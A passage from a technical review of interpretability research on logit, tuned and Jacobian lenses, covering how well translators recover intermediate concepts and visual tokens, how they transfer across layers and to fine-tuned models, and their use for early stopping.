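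The lenses as a group also did better than linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from the hidden states. But stronger edits often made the text incoherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues could still steer the models on simple topics with both the logit and tuned lenses. For such topics, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in describing the lenses' usefulness for intervention as "largely absent".

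### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The 2023 experiments found that a translator depends on much the same directions as the model, and the 2026 comparison found that it hides the model's intermediate steps. Both can be true. Suppose a translator adds 2 to the score of "Mars" and 1 to the score of "red" when the hidden state represents Mars. It also adds 3 to the score of every colour when the state indicates that the question asks for one. On the question about the fourth planet, "red" scores 4, the other colours score 3 and "Mars" scores 2. The lens's top prediction is "red" even if no layer has yet combined the two pieces of information.

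Erasing the direction for Mars gives every colour a score of 3, so the lens no longer prefers "red". If the model works out its answer from Mars, it also stops answering "red", so the direction influences both predictions, as in causal basis extraction. Replacing Mars with Neptune would shift both predictions toward "blue", as stimulus-response alignment requires. But the lens ranks every colour above "Mars", so it would do badly in a search for the intermediate step.

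The 2023 experiments thus test whether the lens bases its predictions on directions that affect the model's output, but not whether its top token describes what those directions represent. The KL loss doesn't reward an accurate description, because the target at every layer is the model's final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses such lenses to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models, repeats the criticism that the loss is correlational and that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer. Skipping ahead is desirable, however, when the lens is meant to estimate what the model will output.

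The choice of text and model may widen the contrast. Belrose and colleagues ran their interventions on ordinary text with models of 160 and 410 million parameters. These models probably do little multi-step reasoning within one prediction, so there are few unspoken steps for the translated predictions to skip.

### How well do the 2026 results hold up on other models?

Published replications of the Jacobian lens compare it mainly with the logit lens, so the evidence that the tuned lens does poorly on intermediate steps still comes from Anthropic's own tests. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the results for the multilingual and typo prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also treats the association prompts as a success despite their low scores, because only one exact word was scored as correct. It did not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, and gives experimental error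 or a weaker model as possible reasons.

A small attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium failed more broadly. The lens ranked the model's top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at almost all of the 23 in the medium one. This alone is unsurprising, since the Jacobian lens is also the weakest of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. But it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, a task that should have suited it. The experiments did not search for intermediate concepts or test a tuned lens, so they add no evidence about the tuned lens. They suggest that the Jacobian lens may need larger models.

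A lens can achieve a good typical rank by favouring common tokens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens, all generic, such as commas. A translator with a long bias vector could benefit in the same way. The search for intermediate concepts is less vulnerable because its targets are specific words such as "Mars", which a preference for commas pushes down.

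The Jacobian lens also misses concepts, especially in early layers. *R-Lens* changes how the gradient passes back through the normalisation and feed-forward layers, to keep errors from building up. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. It had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. So if an early layer's readings are meaningless under every lens, as they were in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the problem may be the lenses rather than a lack of content in the layer. *R-Lens* doesn't test translators either.

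### Visual tokens

The next token is an especially poor description of the hidden state when the input is an image. A common way to make a language model accept images is to divide each image into patches, encode the patches as vectors, and use a small network to map these vectors into the model's input space. The model then processes these "visual tokens" alongside the text. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lenses can reveal what each patch shows.

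The researchers trained translators on visual tokens only, with a recipe close to the 2023 one, for four combinations of language model and image encoder. They then gave GPT-5 the image with the patch marked and the lens's top five words. A reading counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. The table shows the share of interpretable readings, averaged over layers.

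| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens on one combination and did worse on the other three. LatentLens, proposed by Krojer and colleagues, searches the hidden states that the same language model produces for about three million image captions. It finds the most similar ones and reports the words at those positions, without using the output matrix. Its high scores mean that the hidden states do contain readable information about the patches.

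The tuned lens fails here largely because its translators are trained to match the model's final output. These models learned to describe images from a loss on the caption alone, so their outputs at the image patches were never trained to describe those patches. Even a translator that matches these outputs perfectly may produce irrelevant words. The full stops and line endings in the intermediate-concept tests are a milder form of the same problem.

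The training target does not obviously explain the largest drop in interpretability. With OLMo and CLIP, the translators improved the readings in early layers but lowered the share of interpretable readings by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A translator this close to the output should need to change little, and its starting point and weight decay both push it towards leaving the state unchanged. One possible cause is the small amount of training data. The translators had about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images, against 66 million tokens in the 2023 recipe, and each of OLMo's matrices has almost 17 million entries. Another possible cause is that the last layers replace a description of the patch with an irrelevant prediction, which a well-trained translator would reproduce a few layers early. Measuring the translators' KL divergence on new images would help to decide between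 these causes, because a low value would mean that the translators had learned to match the model's final predictions.

### Would a tuned lens hide an English detour?

Some researchers avoided the tuned lens for this kind of reason before the 2026 comparison. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied whether Llama 2 passes through English when it processes other languages. One task gave the model four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could track the probability of each version through the layers.

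With the logit lens, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The probability of the English word, "flower", then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word became dominant in the last five layers. They argued that a tuned lens would "optimize away" this signal, because it is trained to map internal states to the final, non-English prediction even if those states correspond to English.

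Wendler and colleagues gave this as a reason for their choice but did not train a tuned lens to test it. The later results on Sonnet 4.5 support the prediction. On a multilingual prompt about opposites, the logit and Jacobian lenses showed the English "big" or "large" before the final answer, while the tuned lens showed the final answer from early layers onward, with "big" only at lower ranks.

The effect probably depends on the text used to train the translators, as it did for the English and Chinese maps that He and colleagues compared. English makes up almost 90% of Llama 2's training data. A translator trained on a similar mixture would replace "flower" with a Chinese word only if the hidden state already indicated that the next word should be Chinese. If the hidden state lacked that information, or an affine map couldn't use it, the lens could exaggerate the English stage instead of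 removing it.

The logit lens also does not prove that the model translates into English first. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises the possibility that English tokens have longer output vectors, which would give them more extreme scores and so more places among the top tokens.

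## Does a translator trained for one layer work at another?

If representations drift gradually across layers, a translator should still work at nearby layers but get worse with distance. One can check this by comparing the translators' matrices or by swapping translators between layers and comparing their predictions, though the two checks can disagree.

The low-rank translators showed that very different matrices can make nearly the same predictions. But if one coordinate is very large in every hidden state, a tiny change in a single matrix entry that multiplies it can shift another coordinate enough to change the top token.

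### The transfer penalty

Belrose and colleagues exchanged the translators of Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers. Let loss(l, l′) be the cross-entropy of the translator trained for layer l when it reads layer l′. The transfer penalty is the rise in loss compared with the translator's own layer:

penalty(l → l′) = loss(l, l′) − loss(l, l)

The penalties for using a translator at a different layer were low overall and lowest between nearby layers, where it usually worked without retraining, with a modest rise in perplexity. This rules out anything like nostalgebraist's imaginary network of arbitrary rotations.

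Each cell of the grid tests A and b together, so the grid does not show which part of the translator stops working as the distance between layers grows. Refitting only b at the new layer would show how much of the penalty comes from a missing offset.

### Drift and outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues compared the penalties with a measure that does not involve translators, the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For two layers with covariance matrices C and D, they computed

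similarity = Σ CᵢⱼDᵢⱼ / √(Σ Cᵢⱼ² · Σ Dᵢⱼ²)

This is the Frobenius cosine, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. Scaling all of a layer's hidden states by the same factor does not change it. But the formula multiplies variances together, so one coordinate with a very large variance can determine the result. The table shows this for three coordinates that vary independently.

| Variances in one layer | Variances in another | Similarity | Similarity without the third coordinate |
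|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 100 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 4, 1, 100 | 1, 4, 100 | 0.999 | 0.47 |

In the first row, an outlier in one layer makes two otherwise identical layers look different. In the second, an outlier in both layers hides a real difference.

Pythia 12B has two such outlier dimensions, which appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. After Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity fell smoothly with the number of layers between two hidden states. This is their main evidence for representational drift. The final layer is an exception, since its covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it.

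The transfer penalty and the covariance similarity had a rank correlation of −0.78, so translators tended to transfer best between layers with similar covariances. Part of this correlation may only reflect distance, because penalties rise and similarities fall as layers get further apart. Comparing only pairs of layers that are equally far apart would show how much of the correlation remains.

Covariance also cannot detect every change of basis. If two coordinates have the same variance and vary independently, rotating every hidden state by 90 degrees in their plane leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. But a translator trained on the original states would give wrong predictions for the rotated ones, such as "dog" instead of "cat".

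### Why the penalty depends on the direction of transfer

The transfer penalty between two layers depends on which one the translator was trained on, even though covariance similarity is the same in both directions. The penalty is higher when the translator is trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions (layer 5 or later) and tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case. Belrose and colleagues report this asymmetry without explaining it.

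A translator trained on a later layer may fail at an early one because it relies on an outlier coordinate. If that coordinate is large in every hidden state of the later layers, the translator's matrix can use it to add an implicit constant to the output. In an early layer the coordinate is close to zero, so the constant disappears and the logit lens error it corrected returns.

Using an early-layer translator at a later layer avoids this problem. The gradient for each column of the translator's matrix is proportional to the matching coordinate of the hidden state, so if a coordinate is near zero in early layers, training there leaves its column close to that of the identity matrix. When that coordinate has an outlier value in a later layer, the translator passes it on unchanged, without spreading it to other coordinates.

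But normalisation works against this asymmetry. An unexpected outlier makes the translated state much longer, so rescaling it to standard length shrinks every other coordinate. If "cat" and "dog" score 1.5 and 0.8 after the final normalisation without the outlier, they might score 0.17 and 0.09 with it, which is close to a guess. The implicit constant can explain the asymmetry only if it outweighs this effect.

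The implicit constant also requires the outlier coordinates to have a large average. High variance does not guarantee this, because a few positions with extreme values could produce it alone. This may be the case in GPT-2. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* traced the largest entries of a Jacobian lens to two of the model's three known outlier dimensions. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the fit improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. If Pythia's outliers also occur mainly at the start of a text, they cannot supply a constant at the remaining positions.

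A simpler explanation comes from the definition of the penalty. The layers without outliers are also the earliest, and they contain less information about the next token, so a translator moved there would have a higher loss even if the bases matched perfectly.

### How the baseline can hide a mismatch

The penalty combines two quantities that one can separate:

penalty(l → l′) = [loss(l, l′) − loss(l′, l′)] + [loss(l′, l′) − loss(l, l)]

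The first bracket is the extra loss from using the transferred translator instead of the target layer's own. The second bracket is the difference between the two layers' losses with their own translators, which doesn't depend on transfer. It is usually negative when the target layer is deeper, because deeper layers give better predictions.

Suppose layer 10's translator has a loss of 5 bits on its own layer and layer 20's has a loss of 4 bits on its own. Suppose also that each translator, when used on the other layer, has a loss half a bit higher than the translator trained for that layer.

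| Translator | Loss on layer 10 | Loss on layer 20 | Transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for layer 10 | 5.0 bits | 4.5 bits | −0.5 bits |
| Trained for layer 20 | 5.5 bits | 4.0 bits | +1.5 bits |

The mismatch adds the same loss in both directions, but the penalties differ by 2 bits. The first penalty is even negative, as if the translator worked better at the other layer than at the one it was trained for. Low penalties above the diagonal of such a grid are therefore weak evidence that the layers share a basis.

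The average of the two penalties is 0.5 bits, which is the loss the mismatch itself adds. Averaging always cancels the difference between the layers' own losses, because that difference enters the two penalties with opposite signs. One could therefore correct the published grid without training anything, by averaging each penalty with the penalty for the same two layers swapped. Comparing the two penalties would also test whether outliers cause the asymmetry. Without outliers, the penalties should differ by about twice the gap between the layers' own losses. A sudden extra difference for pairs that straddle layer 5 would suggest that outliers are responsible.

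Even a corrected penalty of zero would not prove that two layers share a basis, because a translator that ignores its input and always outputs the average token frequencies has the same loss on every layer. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the bias vector accounted for the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens. If early translators in Pythia 12B are similar, low penalties among them may be weak evidence about the hidden states. Dividing each penalty by the native translator's gain over a constant prediction addresses this. A penalty of half a bit is minor if the native translator gains 4 bits, but it cancels the whole gain if that gain is only half a bit.

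### Comparing the matrices themselves

Belrose and colleagues exchanged translators between layers but did not compare their matrices. Lombardo and colleagues compared the matrices in 2026, using eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they took W, the difference between the translator's matrix A and the identity, and found the input directions along which W changes the hidden state most (its leading right singular vectors). They kept between 1% and 50% of the directions and measured how much the subspaces spanned by these directions overlap between neighbouring layers.

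The score is the average cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Two walls that meet in the corner of a room share the vertical direction and are otherwise perpendicular, so their angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their score is 0.5.

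In all eight models, the score rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last fifth. Deeper models had longer plateaus, by 0.89 layers per additional layer in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2, while the rise and the fall took up a nearly fixed number of layers. Neighbouring translators thus read the most similar directions in the middle of the network, so exchanging them there should degrade their predictions least.

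The height of the plateau is harder to interpret than its shape because even unrelated subspaces score above zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random subspaces score about 0.33 if each spans 15% of the dimensions, and 0.64 if each spans half. This chance level is the same at every layer, so it cannot produce the rise and fall.

However, unstable training could also produce the rise. The data leave much of an early translator's matrix undetermined, so its leading directions may be partly noise. The translators for two neighbouring layers would then have unrelated leading directions even if the layers shared a basis. Lombardo and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which scales up small gradients, so matrix entries without a useful signal can still change randomly. Comparing translators trained from different random seeds at the same layer would show how much similarity to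 expect when the basis is the same.

The score also doesn't measure how a translator transforms its input directions. W and −W have the same input directions and would score 1, but they push the hidden state in opposite ways. High overlap between neighbouring layers therefore does not imply that their translators are interchangeable. Lombardo and colleagues did not swap translators between layers, so no model has measurements of both overlap and transfer.

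*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trains translators for base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, using squared error on the final hidden state and about 8,200 training points per layer. It measures the percentage by which each translator reduces the error of the identity map. This percentage was larger in later layers in all six models, which the paper interprets as a sign that the residual stream gradually rotates from the input embedding's frame toward the unembedding's.

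If the stream rotates toward the unembedding, the last layers are nearly aligned with it and need the smallest corrections. The larger percentage reductions at late layers are compatible with this drift, because a percentage reduction also depends on the initial error. Suppose the identity map has an error of 100 at an early layer and the best translator reduces it only to 80, because later layers have yet to add most of the content. At a late layer, the error might fall from 20 to 4. The reduction rises from 20% to 80%, although the error removed shrinks from 20 to 16. The result mostly reflects how predictable the final state is.

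*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian lens's token vectors between all pairs of layers of Sonnet 4.5. The layers form three blocks: the first third, a long middle and a few layers at the end. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the researchers sampled only some layers. The transitions are more gradual in some other models.

The comparison behind these blocks uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), so it cannot show where the basis changes. CKA checks whether tokens with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. *E04 — Centered Kernel Alignment*, a reference page on the method, notes that the result does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. If every token vector turned by 90 degrees from one layer to the next, CKA would still be 1, but no translator trained for the first layer would work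 at the second.

The same paper also measures the cosine between each token's Jacobian-lens vector and its output vector. This cosine does change under rotation, because the output vectors are the same at every layer. In Sonnet 4.5, it was near zero in the first third of the model, rose to about 0.7 over roughly the next 20 layers (with depth scaled from 0 to 100) and approached 1 at the end. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so by this measure the middle layers' basis still differs substantially from the output's. The low values in the first third are less informative, because the Jacobian-lens vectors there occupy only a small subspace.

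### Skipping a layer

Another test is to delete one of the model's layers. Deleting layer 10, for example, gives layer 11 the hidden state that layer 10 would have received, so layer 11's weights have to work on a state from one layer earlier, much as a transferred translator does.

Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the perplexity. Earlier researchers had found the same in image classifiers with residual connections, including the first layer's special role, but classifiers without such connections did not tolerate deletions.

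The likely reason is that most layers change the hidden state very little. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models run faster, reports that in Meta's OPT models the cosine similarity between the state before and after an update is close to 1. The update is nearly at right angles to the state but much shorter, so adding it barely changes the state's direction. In the first layer the update is larger, and the similarity is low. This could also explain why only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B is indispensable, although the two findings come from different models.

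If two layers have nearly the same hidden state, they must have nearly the same basis, so a translator must transfer between them. We can infer little from this about distant layers, because small updates can accumulate. An update at right angles to the state and a tenth as long turns it by 5.7 degrees. If 35 such updates all point in different directions, they turn the state by 33 degrees. If they keep turning it in the same plane, it passes 90 degrees after 16 layers. We can't distinguish these cases by deleting one layer at a time, but we can with the transfer grid, because it covers pairs of layers at every distance.

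### Nearly linear layers

One can also ask how well a linear map predicts a layer's output from its input. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, subtracted the average hidden state from each layer, scaled the resulting sets of states X and Y to a total length of 1, and computed

linearity = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

The score was close to 1, about 0.99, between neighbouring layers in all the models they tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models.

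Most of this linearity comes from the residual connection. Suppose a layer's update is a tenth as long as its input and unrelated to it, so that no linear map can predict any of the update. A linear map that copies the input, slightly rescaled, still predicts the layer's output with an error of 0.1² / (1 + 0.1²), or about 0.01, which gives a linearity of 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input and scored only the update, the linearity fell considerably. They too attribute the high scores partly to the small size of the updates.

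Two other findings fit this explanation. Average linearity fell during pretraining, so training does not create it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pulled the states of neighbouring layers toward the same direction, and linearity fell at every layer. They suggest that the models compensated with more non-linear processing. The penalty also uses cosine similarity, which includes the average state, while the linearity score subtracts it. A larger constant shared by all states could therefore reduce the penalty without making the layers more linear.

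Even high linearity would not make translators interchangeable. The score allows any matrix A, so a layer that rotated its input by 90 degrees would score the maximum of 1. In a network of such layers, every layer would have an excellent translator that was useless at the neighbouring layers. The transfer penalty measures whether neighbouring layers can share a translator, while linearity bears only on whether good translators exist.

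An average near 1 can also include very large errors on a few tokens, as it did in some layers of OPT-1.3B. Razzhigaev and colleagues suspect that these rare cases matter a lot to the model's behaviour. Even so, removing a few of the most linear layers did little harm, and replacing layers with linear maps trained to imitate them did less harm than removing them.

### Features shared across layers

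A translator only has to preserve the information needed to predict the next token. Researchers can test whether layers share a basis for the rest of the information in the hidden states by using sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each hidden state from a few of the features in their dictionary. They usually train one autoencoder per layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the hidden states of all layers together, using 32 features for each hidden state. They did this mainly for Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

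If layers share a basis and the residual stream preserves information, a feature that becomes active at one layer should stay active in later layers. Lawson and colleagues measured this by the variance of the layer number at which a feature is active. In a six-layer model, a feature equally active at all layers has a variance of 2.9, while one active only at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25.

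Over 10 million tokens, the average feature's variance was 54 to 88% of the variance of all activity combined, so most features appeared at many depths. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's overall value. A typical feature switched on at one layer for one token and at a different layer for another, and rarely stayed on across layers.

These appearances could be short because a feature's direction drifts a little at each layer, so that the autoencoder may soon need a different dictionary entry for the same content. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied the published translators for Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M to the hidden states before the autoencoder, then reversed the translation afterwards. Because translators map every layer toward the output's basis, the researchers expected features to appear at more layers.

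Over many tokens, the variance share instead fell to between 37 and 41%. For single tokens, the share rose, partly because it is a fraction of the feature's overall variance, which had shrunk. The plots for individual prompts showed at most a modest increase in the number of layers at which a feature stayed on.

The effect on reconstruction was mixed too:

| Model | Unexplained variance, without → with translators | Added loss, without → with translators |
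|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.097 → 0.030 | 0.565 → 0.274 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.106 → 0.088 | 0.432 → −0.080 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.081 → 0.073 | 0.414 → 0.827 |

The added loss is the rise in the model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the real hidden state. Translators reduced it in the two smaller models and doubled it in the largest. The unexplained variance fell in all three, but the researchers computed it on the translated states, so a translator could lower it by shrinking hard-to-reconstruct directions, without aligning anything. The added loss for Pythia 160M is negative, which means the model predicted the text slightly better from reconstructed states than from its own. This is a reason to interpret added loss cautiously.

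Lawson and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that point in nearly the same direction but are active at different layers. They found few pairs with a high cosine similarity, so the autoencoder had stored few slightly rotated copies of the same feature. This search would have missed copies rotated by a large angle.

Lawson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on one layer each and tested them on the others, which is their closest counterpart to measuring the transfer penalty. Each autoencoder worked best on its own layer. In Pythia 410M, the reconstruction error changed sharply between the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5. This is close to the depth at which outlier dimensions appear in Pythia 12B, but they do not investigate the cause of the change.

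In Pythia 70M, applying the translators first made these autoencoders work less well on other layers. It should have helped if the translators brought all layers into one basis. The translators' training objective may explain this. The KL loss rewards a translator for aligning whatever affects the next-token prediction, but not for aligning the rest of the hidden state, which an autoencoder also has to reconstruct. Two layers can therefore exchange translators with little effect on the predictions while they encode much of their other content differently.

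## Do translators keep working after the model is fine-tuned?

Developers usually train a base model on general text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations. One base model can have many fine-tuned versions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether translators trained on the base model also work on a fine-tuned version, which would avoid the need to train a new lens for each version.

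### What a transferred lens copies

A transferred lens copies A and b from the base model and takes the unembedding from the fine-tuned model. If h′ is a hidden state in the fine-tuned model and Unembed′ is that model's own unembedding, the prediction is

TransferredLens(h′) = Unembed′(Ah′ + b)

The lens should match the fine-tuned model's final output. Researchers compare it with native translators, which they train on the fine-tuned model itself. Differences in how much information each layer contains affected the transfer penalty between layers, but they can't explain a gap here because both lenses read the same hidden states at the same layer.

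If the transferred lens does as well as the native one, fine-tuning has largely preserved how that layer's coordinates relate to the output's, at least for the features the lens uses. The hidden states may still have changed. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer a dangerous request with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The middle layer's state for that request changes, but the old translator still works if the direction for "Sorry" hasn't changed.

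A translator can fail after fine-tuning for several reasons. Fine-tuning may have changed the middle layer's basis, so the translator's matrix A reads the wrong directions. It may have changed the final layer's basis, so A puts the right content into coordinates that no longer match the new unembedding. Or both bases may be intact but the later layers process the same content differently, so the translator still predicts what the old layers would have added.

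A good result can also be uninformative. As with transfer between layers, a translator that outputs little more than average token frequencies can pass the test however much the hidden states change. And on text where the fine-tuned model predicts much the same tokens as the base model, a lens that matches the base model's output is already close to the target. One could control for this by applying the base lens to the base model's own hidden states and scoring it against the fine-tuned model's output. If it scores as well as the transferred lens, we can learn little from that text about what fine-tuning changed.

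### LLaMA translators on Vicuna

The first test used Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained one set of translators on LLaMA and another on Vicuna, using RedPajama text for both. They applied both sets and the logit lens to Vicuna and measured each lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output. The test texts came from RedPajama and Helpful Harmless, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant.

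The transferred lens did substantially better than the logit lens. On RedPajama, its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the native lens's. On the conversations, the transferred and native lenses did not differ significantly.

Bits per byte is the total divergence over a text divided by the text's length in bytes, where a plain English character takes one byte. Unlike a value per token, it doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. For example, one model might split a 12-letter word into three tokens with a divergence of 2 bits each, and another might split it into two tokens with 3 bits each. Both total 6 bits over 12 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte.

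At about four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token. If Vicuna's probabilities match the text, the transferred lens has 2.3 times the perplexity of the native one. This loss is considerable, but it is the largest that Belrose and colleagues found.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between the outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version, across 66 such pairs. For random pairs of models of the same type, the median is 0.95. On this scale, transferring the lens has, at worst, a somewhat smaller effect than fine-tuning typically has on the output. The scale is rough, however. The divergences are inferred from the probabilities that models give to whole texts, and the estimate for rounding a model's weights to 8 bits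 is 0.44, although such rounding usually changes a model's behaviour very little.

Surprisingly, the transferred lens fell behind the native lens on general text but not on conversations, even though Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations. The lenses' training text may explain this. Both were trained on RedPajama, so the native lens could fit the details of how Vicuna processes that kind of text. Conversations were outside both lenses' training distribution, so the native lens may have lost its advantage there. A native lens trained on conversations would be a stricter comparison.

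Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations the tuned lens uses. They suggest using transferred lenses to monitor how representations change during fine-tuning. Fixed translators suit this better than retrained ones, which would adapt to the changes and could hide them.

### Instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters

Trimigno and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on larger models. They trained translators on the base versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B, then applied the translators to the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. The test prompts came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of such requests.

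Their measure is the average gap between the transferred lens and a native, full-rank lens over the L layers:

gap = (1/L) Σ |KL of transferred lens − KL of native lens|

The gap was 0.06 to 0.13 for full-rank translators and 0.16 to 0.28 for low-rank translators, whose matrices can change the hidden state in only a limited number of directions. Part of the low-rank gap comes from the rank restriction rather than from transfer, because the native lens in the comparison is full-rank and low-rank translators already trailed full-rank ones by 0.12 to 0.15 on the base models.

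An average over layers can hide large gaps at a few of them. In a 64-layer model, an average gap of 0.13 could mean 0.13 at every layer, or 1.04 at eight layers and zero at the rest.

The 2026 gaps are hard to compare with the 2023 result because their unit is uncertain. If it is nats per token, a gap of 0.13 is about 0.05 bits per byte, well below the 2023 value of 0.3. If it is bits per byte, the two results are closer. The 2023 value is also a worst case, while the 2026 values are averages.

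Top-token agreement, which is easier to interpret, rose sharply after the middle of the network with transferred translators and exceeded 80%. It was 4 to 8 percentage points lower for the low-rank lens than for the full-rank one.

### Stopping the model early

If a lens already predicts the final token at a middle layer, the model could skip the remaining layers. Trimigno and colleagues tested this with low-rank translators from the base models, again on the instruction-tuned versions. The model stops at a layer when the lens's confidence gap between its top two tokens exceeds

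0.9λ + 0.1·e^(−4i/N)

Here i is the token's position, N is the average input length, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the gap has to exceed 0.55 at the start of a text but only about 0.45 by position N. One reason to be stricter near the start is that a mistake there can affect more of the text that follows.

About half of the tokens stopped early, and the lens agreed with the model's final choice on over 90% of those. This rate is higher than the agreement over all tokens partly because the rule selects the tokens on which the lens is most confident.

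Even at this accuracy, stopping early could change most long replies. If half the tokens stop early and a tenth of those differ from the model's final choice, 5% of all tokens change. A 100-token reply then has only a 0.6% chance of staying the same, assuming errors are independent. Many of the changes may be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

The time saved is also uncertain, because Trimigno and colleagues report how many tokens stopped but not how much faster the model ran. A 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers needs about 500 million multiplications per token for each layer. The unembedding needs about as many if the model has 5,120 coordinates and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Checking the lens after every layer would therefore roughly double the computation per layer, and only tokens that stopped in the first half of the network would save any. Checking at a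 few chosen layers would avoid most of this extra computation.

### Which unembedding should the lens use?

An experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a fine-tuned model's own unembedding is not always a better choice than the base model's. The researchers applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B to three later checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after preference training (DPO), and after the full training process. The models worked through additions step by step, with lines such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". At layer 23 of 32, the researchers recorded the rank of the correct next token, using either the checkpoint's own unembedding or the base model's.

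| Median rank of the next token | Before the carried digit, own unembedding | Before the carried digit, base unembedding | Before the result, own unembedding | Before the result, base unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the carried digit, the final checkpoint's unembedding does about as badly as random guessing from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The base unembedding, which the lens uses, recovers the digit from the same hidden states, so they still encode it. The final checkpoint's unembedding works well a few tokens later, before the result, so a simple change of basis that affects every position alike can't explain the failure.

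The experiment covers only 30 steps, chosen because later reasoning depended on them strongly. It also scores the lens on the next token in the written text, not on agreement with the checkpoint's output. Translators may behave differently, because their training makes the whole translated state, including the constant b, readable by the base unembedding. Running transferred translators with both unembeddings would show whether they do.

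The lens needs the fine-tuned model's own unembedding to estimate what that model will output. The base unembedding stays constant, which is an advantage when comparing hidden states across checkpoints, so the researchers used it in their main comparisons.

A mismatch at the output is plausible because fine-tuning seems to change the last layers most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models layer by layer using CKA, a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was about 0.7 to 0.9. CKA ignores rotations, so it could miss a change of basis in the earlier layers.

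### Probes on distilled models

The lens tests cover ordinary chat and instruction tuning, but work on other tools gives some indication of how heavier training might affect translators. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied linear probes, which score a hidden state along a single direction. For four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos trained a probe to separate unsafe prompts from safe prompts that contain the same alarming words. One safe prompt, for example, is "How can I kill a Python process?"

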